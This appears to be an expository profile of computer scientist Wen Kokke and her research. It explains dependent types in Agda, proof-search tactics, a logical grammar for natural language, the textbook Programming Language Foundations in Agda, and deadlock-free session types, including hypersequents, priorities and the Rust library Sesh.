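# Wen Kokke: from Agda and session types to neural network verification

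## Studies, research posts and the ideas behind them

Wen Kokke is a computer scientist who works on programming languages, particularly those that let a machine check whether a program does what its author intended. She studied at Utrecht University and the University of Edinburgh, co-created a textbook on the language Agda, and helped design Vehicle, a language for stating and verifying properties of neural networks. She now works at Well-Typed, a consultancy specialising in the programming language Haskell.

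She wrote two master's theses. The first, *NLQ* (2016), was for the Computing Science programme at Utrecht, where the computational linguist Michael Moortgat and the computer scientist Wouter Swierstra advised her. She dates it December 2015 in her own list, *Publications*, but Utrecht added it to its repository in March 2016, which probably explains the later year. She dates the second, "Races in Classical Linear Logic", August 2017 and doesn't name a university. It is very likely from Edinburgh, since she was giving talks there by November 2016 and her profile page for ICFP 2017, the main conference on functional programming, lists her at the University of Edinburgh.

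Her doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Propositions As Sessions Taken Apart* (September 2024), is about session types, which state the order and kind of messages that programs exchange. She worked closely there with Philip Wadler, one of the designers of Haskell, who wrote the Agda textbook and several papers with her, but the citation she published for the thesis does not list a supervisor.

Kokke's research posts are harder to date. According to Well-Typed, her postdoctoral research at Edinburgh was on property-based testing for compilers, while at two other Scottish universities, Strathclyde and Heriot-Watt, she built a language for verified machine learning. That account gives no years, so the best evidence is her listed affiliation at conferences and on papers. It was Edinburgh at POPL 2022 (a conference on the principles of programming languages), Strathclyde at POPL in January 2023, and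 Edinburgh again at ICFP 2023 and POPL 2024. But *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) still lists her at Strathclyde in January 2024, the same month as POPL 2024. Papers often list the university where an author did the work, and profile pages can be out of date. She was probably at Strathclyde first and took the Edinburgh postdoc second, but the affiliations don't settle the order. Either way, she was working as a researcher on Vehicle well before she finished her doctorate.

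By September 2025 she was at Well-Typed, where she released *eventlog live 0.1.0.1* (2025), an early version of a tool for monitoring Haskell programs in real time. Her profile for ICFP/SPLASH 2025 also lists Well-Typed as her employer. In 2026 she contributed to the work described in Well-Typed's *Haskell ecosystem report Q1 2026*, served on the programme committee of the Haskell Symposium at ICFP 2026, and in November uploaded a further version of the monitoring tool, *eventlog-live* (2026). The start and end dates of all her posts are undocumented, as is the start of her PhD. The dates of her post at Heriot-Watt are the least clear. Her papers with Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who led the Vehicle work there, go back to 2020, but they don't establish when she was employed there.

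### Types, proofs and Agda

Most of her work relies on type systems. A type system is a set of rules that classify the parts of a program and reject certain errors before the program runs. For example, it rejects a program that passes text to a function expecting a number. In most languages, types are fairly coarse. The type "list of numbers" includes the empty list, so a program that takes the first element of a list can pass every check and still crash.

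A dependent type is a type that can mention values, such as "list of length 3". Agda, the language Kokke has used most in her research on proofs, has dependent types, and a list whose type records its length looks like this in it:

```
data Vec (A : Set) : ℕ → Set where
  []  : Vec A 0
  _∷_ : {n : ℕ} → A → Vec A n → Vec A (1 + n)

head : {A : Set} {n : ℕ} → Vec A (1 + n) → A
head (x ∷ xs) = x
```

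The first three lines define the lists. The empty list has length 0, and putting an element of type A in front of a list of length n makes a list of length 1 + n. The last two lines define `head`, which returns the first element. `head` accepts only lists of length 1 + n, which is never zero, so calling it on the empty list is a type error. For the same reason, the programmer does not have to define `head` for the empty list in Agda.

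Types can also relate a function's input to its output. A function that joins two lists can have the type `Vec A m → Vec A n → Vec A (m + n)`. If the programmer accidentally drops an element, the lengths no longer add up and Agda rejects the definition. The type guarantees only the length of the result, so Agda would still accept a function that shuffled the elements. To rule that out, the programmer has to write a more precise type.

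Types can also express mathematical statements, through a correspondence that computer scientists call propositions as types. A logical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. Wadler calls this connection between logic and computation a pun when he introduces the Agda textbook in *Recent papers*, a list on his website. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "for every number n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n). The type of the result mentions n, so this function needs dependent types.

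For example, a programmer can prove in Agda that n + 0 = n for every n by writing a recursive function. Agda can't establish this by computation alone, because it computes a sum by examining the first number, which is unknown here. For n = 0, both sides compute to 0. For 1 + n, the function calls itself to get a proof for n and then adds one to both sides. Mathematicians call this proof by induction. Programmers need the proof when they append an empty list to a list of length n, because the result has length n + 0 and Agda will not accept it as a list of length n without the proof.

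A function that calls itself forever could have any type and would therefore "prove" any statement, so Agda checks that functions terminate and cover every case. With these checks, Agda is also a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of the formal proofs people write in it. People still have to write those steps, many of which are tedious.

### Proof search as an ordinary program

Some proof assistants reduce the tedium with tactics, which are commands that build pieces of a proof automatically. Programmers often write tactics in a different language from the proofs. In *Auto In Agda* (2015), Kokke and Swierstra showed that Agda does not need a separate language by writing a proof-search tactic as an ordinary Agda program. The tactic uses the method of Prolog, an older programming language in which a program is a list of rules and the computer answers a query by reasoning backwards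 from it.

The program relies on reflection, a feature of Agda that turns a piece of code into data that other code can inspect, and turns such data back into code. Suppose we have three rules about even numbers:

- `zero`: 0 is even.
- `step`: if n is even, then 2 + n is even.
- `sum`: if m and n are both even, then m + n is even.

We now want to prove that if x is even, then x + 2 is even. Agda first quotes the goal, so the tactic receives the statement "x + 2 is even" as a data structure, together with the assumption that x is even. The tactic then looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the goal. `zero` doesn't match. Neither does `step`, because the tactic compares the shapes of expressions without doing arithmetic, and x + 2 has a different shape from 2 + n, which `step` writes as two successors of n. The conclusion of `sum` does match, with m as x and n as 2. (Finding such values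 is called unification.) This leaves two smaller goals, "x is even" and "2 is even". The assumption proves the first. For the second, `step` matches with n as 0, which leaves "0 is even", and `zero` proves that.

The search has produced a tree of rules in which `sum` is applied to the assumption and to `step` of `zero`. In the last stage, the tactic turns this tree into an Agda term, which Agda puts where the proof should go and checks like any other code. A mistake in the search program may therefore cause it to miss a proof or build a term that Agda rejects, but it cannot get a false statement accepted.

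The method works only on first-order terms, so the search cannot construct a function to fill a gap in a rule. The user also has to supply useful rules and limit the depth of the search, since backward reasoning can go on forever (`sum` can always split a goal into two more). Haskell's type classes rely on a similar search through rules, which lets a compiler derive how to print a list of pairs from how to print the parts. Kokke and Swierstra combined their tactic with a feature called instance arguments to get type classes in Agda. The code is for Agda 2.4.2, and the paper's source files are themselves Agda programs.

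### Parsing a sentence by proving a theorem

Kokke's Utrecht thesis applies the same ideas to natural language. NLQ is a grammar in the form of a logic. Every word has a type, and parsing a sentence means proving that the types of its words combine into the type s, for "sentence".

NLQ starts from the Lambek calculus, in which a word's type can specify what the word combines with on either side. The type np\s takes a noun phrase (np) on its left and gives a sentence (s), while s/np takes the noun phrase on its right. "John" and "Mary" have type np, and the verb "likes" has type (np\s)/np, so it takes an np from the right and then another from the left. In "John likes Mary", "likes" combines with "Mary" to give np\s, which combines with "John" to give s. This completes a proof, and because proofs are programs, it can also compute the sentence's meaning by applying the meaning of "likes" first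 to Mary and then to John. NLQ uses a non-associative version of the calculus, so the grouping of the words matters as well as their order.

Quantifiers, words like "every" and "someone", are where this gets difficult. Take the sentence "Someone read every book." It has two readings:

- There is one person who read all of the books: ∃x ∀y (book(y) → read(x, y)).
- Every book has some reader, possibly a different one each time: ∀y (book(y) → ∃x read(x, y)).

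The quantifier "every book" appears where an ordinary object would, but its meaning applies to the whole sentence. The linguists Chris Barker and Chung-chieh Shan had designed a logic, NL<sub>CL</sub>, with a rule that moves the quantifier out of the sentence and leaves a gap. The sentence with the gap, such as "someone read ___", is a function from noun phrases to sentences, which the quantifier takes as its argument.

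So the two readings come from two proofs. Suppose we work backwards from the whole sentence. If the proof lifts "someone" first and then lifts "every book" out of what remains, "someone" has the wider scope and the proof computes the first reading. If it lifts "every book" first, it computes the second.

Kokke built NLQ as an extension of Barker and Shan's logic, and part of the work was making sure that a computer could find these two proofs and no others. One of Barker and Shan's rules could always insert another empty unit into the sentence, so a search might never stop. Kokke restricted the rule by adding a new symbol, **Q**, to the types, so that only phrases with **Q** in their type can move. Quantifiers also moved one small step at a time, so when two of them moved, their steps could interleave in many different orders, producing many proofs with the same meaning. Linguists call this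 spurious ambiguity. NLQ removes it with a single rule that moves a quantifier the whole way at once. In NLQ, a search for a proof always ends, and different proofs correspond to different readings.

NLQ also covers cases where quantifiers can't move freely. In "Mary said every guest left", "every guest" normally stays inside the clause after "said", which linguists call a scope island. In NLQ, "said" takes a sentence with a marker around it, and no rule moves a phrase past the marker. But an indefinite such as "a friend of mine" seems to escape the island, since "Every critic said a friend of mine wrote the play" can be about one particular friend. Relaxing the marker to allow this would let "every" out as well. Kokke's solution keeps the syntax and changes how meanings are computed from proofs, so that an indefinite can take the rest of the sentence as an argument without moving.

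According to the description of her *NLQ* code repository, she formalised the calculus in Agda and then translated it into Haskell with an algorithm for proof search. She used Agda to get the rules right and Haskell to run the parser. She archived the repository in February 2024.

### Testing compilers and designing generics for Go

Proofs take a lot of work, and for a large program such as a compiler, testing is often the realistic option. Property-based testing, the subject of her Edinburgh postdoc, is somewhere between proof and ordinary testing. An ordinary test checks one example. *Covering All the Bases* (2023) explains that in property-based testing, the programmer expresses in code a property that should hold for all inputs, and writes a generator that produces random inputs to test it on. For example, reversing a list twice should give back the original list. The method began with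 QuickCheck, a Haskell library, and has since spread to many languages.

A compiler's inputs are programs, so the generator is the hard part to write. Random text is almost never a valid program, and a program with a type error never reaches the optimiser, where subtle bugs tend to be. The generator therefore has to follow the typing rules as it builds each program. The property to test is also less obvious, because nobody knows in advance what a random program should output. One answer is to compile each program with different optimisation settings and compare the results, because optimisation should change a program's speed but not its behaviour. Feitosa and Ribeiro (2024) ran 10,000 such tests on GHC, the main Haskell compiler. Such tests can expose bugs but can't show that there are none. Kokke's list of publications contains no paper on the subject, so which compilers she tested and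 what she found are undocumented.

Rob Pike, one of the creators of Google's language Go, asked Wadler for help adding generics, which let programmers write code once (for lists of anything, say) and use it with many types. Griesemer, Hu and colleagues (2020) responded in *Featherweight Go* with a tiny formal model of Go, a second model with generics, and a translation from the second to the first that makes a separate copy of generic code for each type it needs. They proved that the translation preserves types and behaviour. They also credit their work with moving the Go team's proposal from "contracts", a new and unclear notion, to interfaces, which Go already had. The model leaves out a good deal of Go, and *Welterweight Go* (2026) criticises it for treating structures with different names as different types even where Go would accept one in place of the other. Kokke was one of *Featherweight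 Go*'s eight authors, two of them at Google, and the paper does not specify what each contributed.

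## Programming Language Foundations in Agda

*Programming Language Foundations in Agda* (PLFA) is a free online textbook by Wadler, Kokke and Jeremy Siek, a computer scientist at Indiana University. It teaches programming language theory to final-year undergraduates and first-year postgraduates. Readers define a small programming language in Agda and prove that its type system works.

Since 2013, Wadler had taught a course on this subject at Edinburgh, most recently from *Software Foundations*, a textbook by Benjamin Pierce and others. Its proofs are in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), where people mostly build proofs with tactics. *Programming Language Foundations in Agda*, a 2018 conference paper with the same title as the book, explains why Wadler stopped using *Software Foundations* after five years. He thought students were spending too much of the course on tactics and too little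 on programming languages. They also had to learn every idea twice. For example, they learned how to build a pair in a program and then separate tactics for proving "A and B", even though a proof of "A and B" is a pair.

### Agda or Coq for teaching

In Agda, students don't need the second lesson, and they write proofs by induction as ordinary recursive functions. A single tactic can replace many lines of proof, so Wadler translated two chapters of *Software Foundations* into Agda to check whether the proofs would get longer. They stayed about the same size, and the translation took him about two days, although he was new to the language.

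Agda was sometimes clumsier. One proof in PLFA, which shows that a program never has two different next steps, has 18 cases, five of which repeat others with the arguments swapped. Wadler wanted to replace these five with one line that swaps the arguments and calls the proof again, but Agda rejected it because neither argument gets smaller, so Agda can't verify that the proof terminates.

The other argument for Agda is that people can read its proofs on the page. A Coq proof is a list of commands that usually doesn't show what remains to be proved after each one. Kokke, Siek and Wadler (2020), in *Programming language foundations in Agda*, compare reading one to following a chess game from the moves without a board. Students can step through the proof on a computer, but Wadler found them reluctant to do this with other people's code, so he suspected that Agda was better for teaching. This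 is plausible, but it is one teacher's impression. The computer scientist Nate Foster suggested testing it empirically, but the paper reports no such test.

Kokke and colleagues limit their case to small classroom examples. They call tactics essential for serious mathematics, such as the proof of the Four-Colour Theorem, and for verifying large programs, such as the C compiler CompCert. Their book leaves out Hoare logic, a method for proving facts about programs that change their variables, because Agda doesn't come with automation like the Coq tactic that *Software Foundations* uses for the leftover arithmetic. They cite *Auto in Agda*, Kokke's earlier work on proof search, as evidence that someone could write such automation.

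### Who wrote it and how it gets published

Wadler wrote most of the first draft between January and June 2018, during a sabbatical in Rio de Janeiro. According to Kokke and colleagues, he wrote Part I, on logic, and Part II, on programming languages, up to the chapter *Untyped*. Siek then added eight chapters, which make up the rest of Part II and all of Part III, on representing the meanings of programs as mathematical objects.

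In PLFA's preface, Wadler calls Kokke his student and thanks her for guiding him through Agda and providing the book's infrastructure. She also helped him teach the first Edinburgh course that used the book. The 2020 paper doesn't credit her with any chapters, and her name probably comes first only because the authors are listed alphabetically.

The infrastructure matters more than it would for most textbooks because the book is also a program. Each chapter is a literate Agda file containing both the explanation and the code. Agda checks the code and generates a web page where readers can click a name to see its definition. Before version 2.6, Agda couldn't highlight code embedded in prose this way, so the team maintained a tool called `agda2html` to do it. The tool also repaired links between chapters and hid arguments that Agda can infer. Agda 2.6 took over almost all of these functions,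 and the team retired the tool.

After every change, an online service called Travis CI rebuilt, tested and published the book. This caught changes that broke a proof, but the text could also change in the middle of a course, so the team kept a separate stable version for teachers. Kokke was still maintaining the build in November 2025. When automatic checks failed on a change Wadler (2025) had proposed, he asked her to fix them.

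### Running a program with two proofs

PLFA's main example is the lambda calculus, a tiny language built around functions. The expression `λx. M` is a function that takes `x` and returns `M`. To run a program, we repeatedly replace a function's parameter with its argument. PLFA's version also has numbers, built from `zero` and `suc` ("one more than"), so 2 is `suc (suc zero)`.

A program has finished when it reaches a value, which is a function, `zero`, or `suc` of another value. But some programs get stuck before then. `zero (suc zero)` tries to use 0 as a function, so it isn't a value and no rule lets it take a step. A type system should reject such programs, and two theorems together prove that this one does. Both are about closed terms, which are programs with no undefined variables:

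- Progress: if M has type A, then either M is a value or M can take a step to some term N.
- Preservation: if M has type A and M takes a step to N, then N also has type A.

By progress, a well-typed program isn't stuck now. By preservation, it will still be well typed after the next step, so progress applies again.

Since proofs in Agda are programs, both theorems are functions that we can run. `progress` takes a proof that M is well typed. It returns either a proof that M is a value or a next term N with a proof that M steps to N. `preserve` takes the proof that M is well typed and the proof of the step, and returns a proof that N is well typed. `progress` can use that proof to find the next step, so calling the two functions in turn runs the program.

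PLFA demonstrates this on a function that applies another function twice, `λs. λz. s (s z)`. If we write `inc` for `λn. suc n`, the function that adds one, then applying `inc` twice to zero should give 2:

```
(λs. λz. s (s z)) inc zero
  →  (λz. inc (inc z)) zero
  →  inc (inc zero)
  →  inc (suc zero)
  →  suc (suc zero)
```

In the first line, the part to the left of `zero` is a function applied to a value, so `progress` replaces `s` with `inc`. `preserve` then returns a proof that the new term is still a number. The second step replaces `z` with `zero` in the same way. In the third line, the outer `inc` is already a value but its argument, `inc zero`, is not, so `progress` reduces the argument first. The last step applies the outer `inc`. When we call `progress` again, it returns a proof that `suc (suc zero)` is a value, so evaluation stops.

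Not every program finishes. The language also has a construct for recursion, `μ`, and `μx. suc x` turns into `suc (μx. suc x)`, then `suc (suc (μx. suc x))`, and so on forever. Agda only accepts functions that terminate, so the evaluator needs a limit on the number of steps. PLFA calls this limit gas, after the fee that users of the cryptocurrency Ethereum pay for computation. Leaving out the part that records each step, the evaluator is:

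```
eval (gas 0)       ⊢L  =  out-of-gas
eval (gas (1 + m)) ⊢L with progress ⊢L
... | done VL   =  done VL
... | step L→M  =  eval (gas m) (preserve ⊢L L→M)
```

Here `⊢L` is the proof that the term L is well typed. With 3 units of gas, the endless program stops at `suc (suc (suc (μx. suc x)))` and the evaluator reports that the gas ran out. Our earlier example takes four steps but needs five units, because the evaluator checks the gas before it checks for a value. The full version also returns the sequence of steps, with a proof that each follows the rules.

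*Software Foundations* also proves both theorems, but it runs programs with a separate tactic. *Progress + Preservation = Evaluation* (Wadler, 2018), posted to the Agda mailing list in July 2018, describes how to combine the two proofs into an evaluator. The proofs must be constructive, meaning that a proof that a next term exists must produce that term. Wadler was surprised that nobody seemed to have published the connection. Danielsson (2018) replied under the same title with related work that went in the opposite direction, from an evaluator to a proof that the types were sound. Oleg Kiselyov later pointed the authors to unpublished notes from 2009 that used a proof of progress to run examples. The authors claim only that they couldn't find the idea in the published literature.

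### Putting the types into the terms

PLFA defines the lambda calculus twice. The first, extrinsic version defines terms and then adds typing rules, so `zero (suc zero)` is a term even though it cannot be given a type. The second, intrinsic version builds the type into each term, much as the lists in the earlier Agda example carry their length, so Agda rejects `zero (suc zero)` as a term.

The intrinsic version also replaces variable names with numbers called de Bruijn indices. Each index is the number of functions between the variable and the function that introduced it. The function that applies `s` twice becomes `λ λ (#1 (#1 #0))`, where `#0` replaces `z` and `#1` replaces `s`.

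Preservation no longer needs its own proof. As PLFA explains, the intrinsic version defines steps only between terms of the same type, so a step that changed the type couldn't be written down. Some of the work moves elsewhere, since the code that replaces a variable with a term now has to preserve types as well. But the total is smaller. Kokke and colleagues counted 451 lines for the extrinsic version and 275 for the intrinsic one, leaving out examples and any proofs that only one version included. The ratio is 1.64, close to the golden ratio. (The paper misprints the division as 451 / 235. The slides by Wadler, Kokke and Siek (2021), in *Programming Language Foundations in Agda*, have the correct 451 / 275.)

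The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of intrinsic typing, because the second version also switches from names to indices. The authors considered the two mixed designs and judged both problematic. But the line count doesn't reflect that the shorter version is more general. It can replace all of a term's variables at once, with terms that contain variables of their own, while the extrinsic version can replace only one variable at a time, and only with a closed term. An extrinsic version with the more general replacement took the authors 695 lines, about two and a half times as many as the intrinsic one.

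Thorsten Altenkirch and Bernhard Reus proposed this representation years earlier, and Wadler learned of its advantages from David Darais, who also taught from the book. PLFA still starts with the extrinsic version because it is more familiar and easier to learn. In the University of Waterloo's *DeBruijn* notes, Prabhakar Ragde, who taught from the book in 2019, calls the intrinsic chapter the "jewel-like heart" of the book's second half. Ragde adds that even the earlier, longer proofs took less work in Agda than in other approaches.

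### Exam results

The evidence on how well students learn from PLFA is thin. Kokke and colleagues report exam results from two of Wadler's courses, at Edinburgh in 2018 and the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro in 2019. Ten students completed each course. The two-hour final exam counted for three quarters of the mark. Students had to define properties of a data structure, such as a list or tree, and prove a theorem about them, then add a feature to either the lambda calculus or a program that infers types.

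Students could use Agda during the exam, and Wadler told them in advance that he expected perfect answers. They practised on two mock exams, one as coursework and one in class under exam conditions. Marks on the second ranged from below 20% to 100%, with a mean of 77.8 and a standard deviation of 27.6. On the final exam, every student got full marks except one in Rio, who had not attended classes or taken the mock.

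These results are impressive, but they don't show that students learn better with Agda than with Coq. Wadler's Edinburgh students had done similarly well over the previous five years with *Software Foundations*. Both groups could see during the exam whether the computer accepted their proofs and fix the ones it rejected, which probably explains many of the full marks. When nearly everyone gets full marks, we also can't tell from the exam whether one group understood the subject better. The results do suggest that students can manage without tactics on problems of this size.

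### Reception

Wadler's conference paper won first place in the best paper award at the 2018 Brazilian Symposium on Formal Methods (SBMF), as Wadler (2018) reported when he and Kokke announced the book. Readers had sent 275 pull requests (proposed changes to the book's files) by 2020, and 41 people contributed them. Most fixed typos, but a fair number made larger improvements.

PLFA's *Table of Contents* lists courses for every year from 2018 to 2026, at universities including Ljubljana, Freiburg and Texas. Siek taught from the book at Indiana University in spring 2026. The University of Edinburgh has closed *Types and Semantics for Programming Languages*, the course for which Wadler wrote the book. The 2026/27 catalogue entry marks the course as "Not being delivered", although PLFA is still on the reading list.

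Readers have also translated PLFA's code into other proof assistants. One translation, PLFaLean, covers Parts II and III in Lean, a proof assistant now popular with mathematicians. Reservoir's *plfl* (2026), an entry in Lean's package index, lists a release from September 2026. Wadler has started a separate *Programming Language Foundations in Lean*. *Software Foundations* is also moving to Lean. Two volumes are complete and a third is in draft, according to Reservoir's *Software Foundations in Lean*. Lean users write most of their proofs with tactics, so the move probably won't resolve Wadler's original complaint about Coq.

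## Session types and programs that cannot deadlock

Many programs consist of processes that run at the same time and exchange messages over channels. An ordinary type system can check that a message is a number, but not that it arrives at the right point in an exchange. Session types, the subject of Kokke's PhD thesis, add this check by giving each end of a channel a type that lists its messages in order.

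Suppose a client sends a number to a server and receives a yes or no, perhaps because the server tests whether the number is prime. The two ends of the channel have these types, where `!` means send and `?` means receive:

```
client:  !Int. ?Bool. end
server:  ?Int. !Bool. end
```

The server's type is the dual of the client's, which is the same protocol with every send and receive swapped. If the two ends of a channel always have dual types, the client can't send text where the server expects a number, and the two can't both be waiting to receive on that channel.

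An endpoint's type changes as the program uses it. After the client sends its number, its endpoint has the type `?Bool. end`. A program that kept the old endpoint could use it to send a second number, which the server doesn't expect. Most session type systems therefore require a program to use each endpoint exactly once. Sending or receiving uses up the endpoint and returns a new one for the rest of the protocol.

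### Two correct channels and a deadlock

Two processes, `main` and `child`, might be connected by two channels. Channel x carries one number from `main` to `child`, and channel y carries one number back.

```
main:   receive n on y, then send n on x
child:  receive m on x, then send m on y
```

Both processes follow the type of each channel. On x, `main` sends one number and `child` receives it, and on y, `child` sends one and `main` receives it. But `main` waits to receive on y before sending on x, and `child` waits to receive on x before sending on y, so they deadlock. The types fix the order of messages within each channel, but not the order between channels.

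In *Deadlock-Free Session Types in Linear Haskell* (2021), Kokke and Ornela Dardha, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, give a version of this program called `woops` and a repaired version called `totallyFine`, in which `main` sends "Hiya!" on x before it receives on y. The processes are connected in the same way in both programs, so a type system that checks only the connections must accept both or reject both.

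### Linear logic and trees

Classical Processes (CP), a small formal language by Wadler, rejects both. Wadler presented it in the paper "Propositions as Sessions", which gave Kokke's thesis its title. CP applies the idea of propositions as types to communication. Its session types are statements in linear logic, its processes are proofs, and each communication simplifies the proof.

In linear logic, a proof has to use each assumption exactly once. This suits channels, since a program should use each endpoint exactly once. In CP, an endpoint of type A ⊗ B sends an A, one of type A ⅋ B receives an A, and both then continue as B. Negation swaps ⊗ and ⅋, so the dual of a session type A is its negation, A⊥.

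To connect two processes, CP uses the cut rule. In ordinary mathematics, a cut corresponds to proving a lemma separately and then using it in another proof. In CP it looks like this:

```
P ⊢ Γ, x : A        Q ⊢ Δ, y : A⊥
----------------------------------
       (νxy)(P | Q) ⊢ Γ, Δ
```

Above the line, P is a process with an endpoint x of type A, and Γ lists its other endpoints. Q has an endpoint y of the dual type, and Δ lists the rest. Below the line, P and Q run in parallel with x connected to y. Cut is the only way to connect processes in CP, and each cut adds exactly one channel between two previously unconnected networks, so the resulting network is always a tree.

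Trees prevent deadlocks because a deadlock needs a circle of processes, each waiting for the next. In a tree, the only way back to the start is over the same channels, so the circle would have to contain two neighbours waiting for each other on one channel. Duality rules this out, since whenever one is waiting to receive on that channel, the other's next step on it is to send.

But CP also rejects many safe programs with circular connections. `totallyFine` is one. Another is a ring of processes that pass a message around, such as the dining philosophers, a standard example in which each philosopher shares a fork with each neighbour. According to Kokke and Dardha (2021), in *Prioritise the Best Variation*, the same restriction applies to all work that derives session types from linear logic in this way.

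### Hypersequents

CP's cut rule both runs two processes in parallel and connects them. The π-calculus, the standard formal language for communicating processes, has a separate construct for each. In CP, we can't write "run P and Q in parallel" on its own, which makes it hard to apply methods developed for the π-calculus.

Kokke, Montesi and Peressotti (2018), in *Better Late Than Never*, split the rule in two. (Fabrizio Montesi and Marco Peressotti are at the University of Southern Denmark.) Their language is Hypersequent Classical Processes (HCP), and in slightly simplified form the two rules are:

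```
P ⊢ Γ      Q ⊢ Δ            P ⊢ Γ, x : A  ∥  Δ, y : A⊥
-----------------           ---------------------------
P | Q ⊢ Γ ∥ Δ                     (νxy)P ⊢ Γ, Δ
```

The symbol ∥ separates independent groups of endpoints, and a hypersequent is a collection of such groups. The rule on the left runs two processes in parallel and keeps their groups apart. The rule on the right connects x and y only if they are in different groups, then merges those groups.

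In `woops`, `main` sends on x the number it received on y, so its ends of x and y depend on each other and belong to one group. The same goes for `child`. Connecting x merges the two groups. Both ends of y are then in the same group, so no rule can connect them and HCP rejects the program.

With parallel processes as a separate construct, Kokke and her co-authors could describe a process by the actions an outside observer would see, and then ask when two processes behave the same. The computer scientist Robert Atkey had pointed out a difficulty with this. If one process receives on x and then on y, and another receives on y and then on x, no CP program can tell them apart, because x and y have to lead to different processes. But bisimilarity, the usual test, compares processes action by action and would distinguish the two.

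HCP solves this with delayed actions, which let a process perform a later action early if it doesn't depend on the ones before it. Kokke and two colleagues then proved that two processes are bisimilar exactly when no surrounding program can distinguish them, and exactly when they have the same mathematical meaning. *Taking Linear Logic Apart* (2019), by the same three authors, covers a version of HCP without delayed actions.

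Jaramillo and Pérez (2025), in *Contrasting Deadlock-Free Session Processes*, found that hypersequents make no drastic difference to which deadlock-free programs we can write. HCP does accept some programs that CP rejects. For example, suppose one process receives on x and then on y, while another sends on x and then on y. CP rejects this program because the processes share two channels. HCP accepts it if the two sends are independent, because the sender's endpoints can then be in different groups. But CP also accepts the program if we split the sender into two processes, one for each channel.

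Delayed actions in HCP let a process receive before its own send has gone through. If two processes each send an empty message before receiving the other's, the program finishes in HCP, but both processes would be stuck if every send had to wait for its receiver. Jaramillo and Pérez proved that reordering independent actions and splitting processes as above can turn any deadlock-free HCP program in their comparison into an equivalent one that runs without delayed actions. CP accepts every part of the new program. Their comparison leaves out recursion and shared servers, so the result may not carry over to those.

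Hypersequents therefore mainly help with reasoning about programs. They bring CP's notation in line with the π-calculus and make the π-calculus's standard methods available for proving that two programs are interchangeable. This helps in proving an optimisation correct, but hypersequents do not let a programmer connect processes in a ring.

### Races

CP also makes it hard for processes to compete for a resource. Its servers can handle any number of clients, but each client gets its own copy of the service. That works for testing prime numbers, but not for selling the last ticket to a concert, where two customers may ask at once and only one can have it. The outcome there depends on whose message arrives first, which programmers call a race.

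In "Towards Races in Linear Logic" (2020), Kokke, J. Garrett Morris and Wadler worked on adding controlled races, which let clients compete for a shared service. Races are often bugs, but these are an intended part of the program. Kokke had earlier written her second master's thesis on races in linear logic. In her publication list, she notes errors in the first published versions of the 2020 paper and *Taking Linear Logic Apart*, and lists corrected versions of both.

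### Priorities

To allow circular connections, a type system has to look at the order of communications across channels. Priorities do this by attaching a number to each communication. Kokke and Dardha give two laws for them:

- An action with a lower priority happens before an action with a higher one.
- The two ends of a communication have the same priority.

Suppose the message on x has priority p and the message on y has priority q. In `woops`, `main` receives on y before it sends on x, so q must be less than p. But `child` receives on x before it sends on y, so p must be less than q. No numbers satisfy both constraints, so the type checker rejects the program. In `totallyFine`, `main` uses x first, so both processes need p to be less than q. The program passes with, for example, p = 0 and q = 1.

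The type checker derives these conditions from the code. For every expression, it tracks when communication starts and finishes. If a program runs M and then N, the last communication in M must have a lower priority than the first one in N. A function can hold an endpoint without using it until another part of the program calls the function, so the function's type records the earliest and latest priorities at which it may communicate.

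Under the rules, the programmer provides the numbers, but a computer could work them out. Kokke and Dardha suggest drawing a graph with an arrow for every "less than" and sorting it so that all arrows point forwards. If the graph has a cycle, there is no solution.

Naoki Kobayashi used a more complicated version of priorities for the π-calculus, Luca Padovani simplified them to single numbers, and Dardha and Simon Gay added them to CP. Kokke and Dardha then brought them to GV ("Good Variation"), a functional language closely related to CP. In GV, one operation, `fork`, creates a channel and starts a process at the other end of it, which again leads to trees. Their version, Priority GV, splits this into two operations. They proved that it is free of deadlocks using a preservation theorem and a progress theorem, the same pair that PLFA uses for the lambda calculus. They chose a functional language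 because results about one are easier to transfer to languages people use.

CP with priorities can prove statements that linear logic can't, so its programs no longer correspond exactly to linear logic proofs. Priority systems also reject some safe programs. Jaramillo and Pérez compared HCP with one of Padovani's priority systems and found that each accepts programs that the other rejects. Researchers still build on priorities, and *Deadlock-free Context-free Session Types* (2025) gives each endpoint a sequence of them.

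### Sesh and dropped channels

Kokke's first library for session types was for Rust, a language designed for fast programs without memory errors. She originally called it Rusty Variation and later renamed it Sesh. With it, the client from the start of this section looks roughly like this:

```
type Client = Send<i32, Recv<bool, End>>;

let s = send(7, s);
let (answer, s) = recv(s)?;
close(s)
```

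The Rust compiler checks that the client follows its type and that the server has the dual type. It also rejects a program that uses the same endpoint twice, because passing `s` to `send` gives up ownership of it. The program continues with the new endpoint that `send` returns.

However, Rust only guarantees that a program uses a value at most once. A program can drop an endpoint halfway through the protocol and still compile. *Intrinsically Typed Sessions With Callbacks* (2023) criticises the use of Rust for session types because the process at the other end would then wait forever.

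Sesh usually avoids this. When a value goes out of use, Rust runs clean-up code called a destructor, which in Sesh marks the session as disconnected. A process waiting to receive then gets an error instead of a message. The `?` in the code above makes the client stop and return this error, which also drops any other sessions it holds. The compiler also warns about endpoints dropped without an explicit `cancel`.

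In *Rusty Variation*, Kokke (2019) argues that a language shouldn't insist on finished protocols, because a process can crash and a network connection can fail whatever the types are, so programs need to handle broken sessions anyway. This is a good argument for cancellation but a weaker one against checking for forgotten steps, since a programmer who accidentally leaves one out gets only a warning and may not find the mistake until the program runs.

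Still, Sesh did better than an earlier Rust library by Jespersen, Munksgaard and Larsen. Programs using that library crashed with a memory error when a server forgot its channel. The library's developers fixed this after Kokke reported it. The library also ignored the labels on a server's options. In Kokke's example, a client requests the square of 42 but gets −42, because the server lists negation first. Sesh represents the options as an ordinary Rust type, so the compiler checks the labels.

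Sesh's `fork` works like the one in GV, so programs that use only `fork` have tree-shaped connections. But in a section titled "What If I Want to Be Evil?", Kokke lists ways to make a program hang anyway:

- The program can loop forever.
- It can skip a destructor, so that the other process never learns that the session is over. Rust has a function for this, `std::mem::forget`, which a programmer is unlikely to call on an endpoint by accident. But data structures that refer to each other in a circle can have the same effect.
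- It can call `new`, which creates a channel without starting a process, and build `woops`. Kokke could not hide `new` because of how Rust exports code, and she notes that programmers sometimes need it for safe circular connections.

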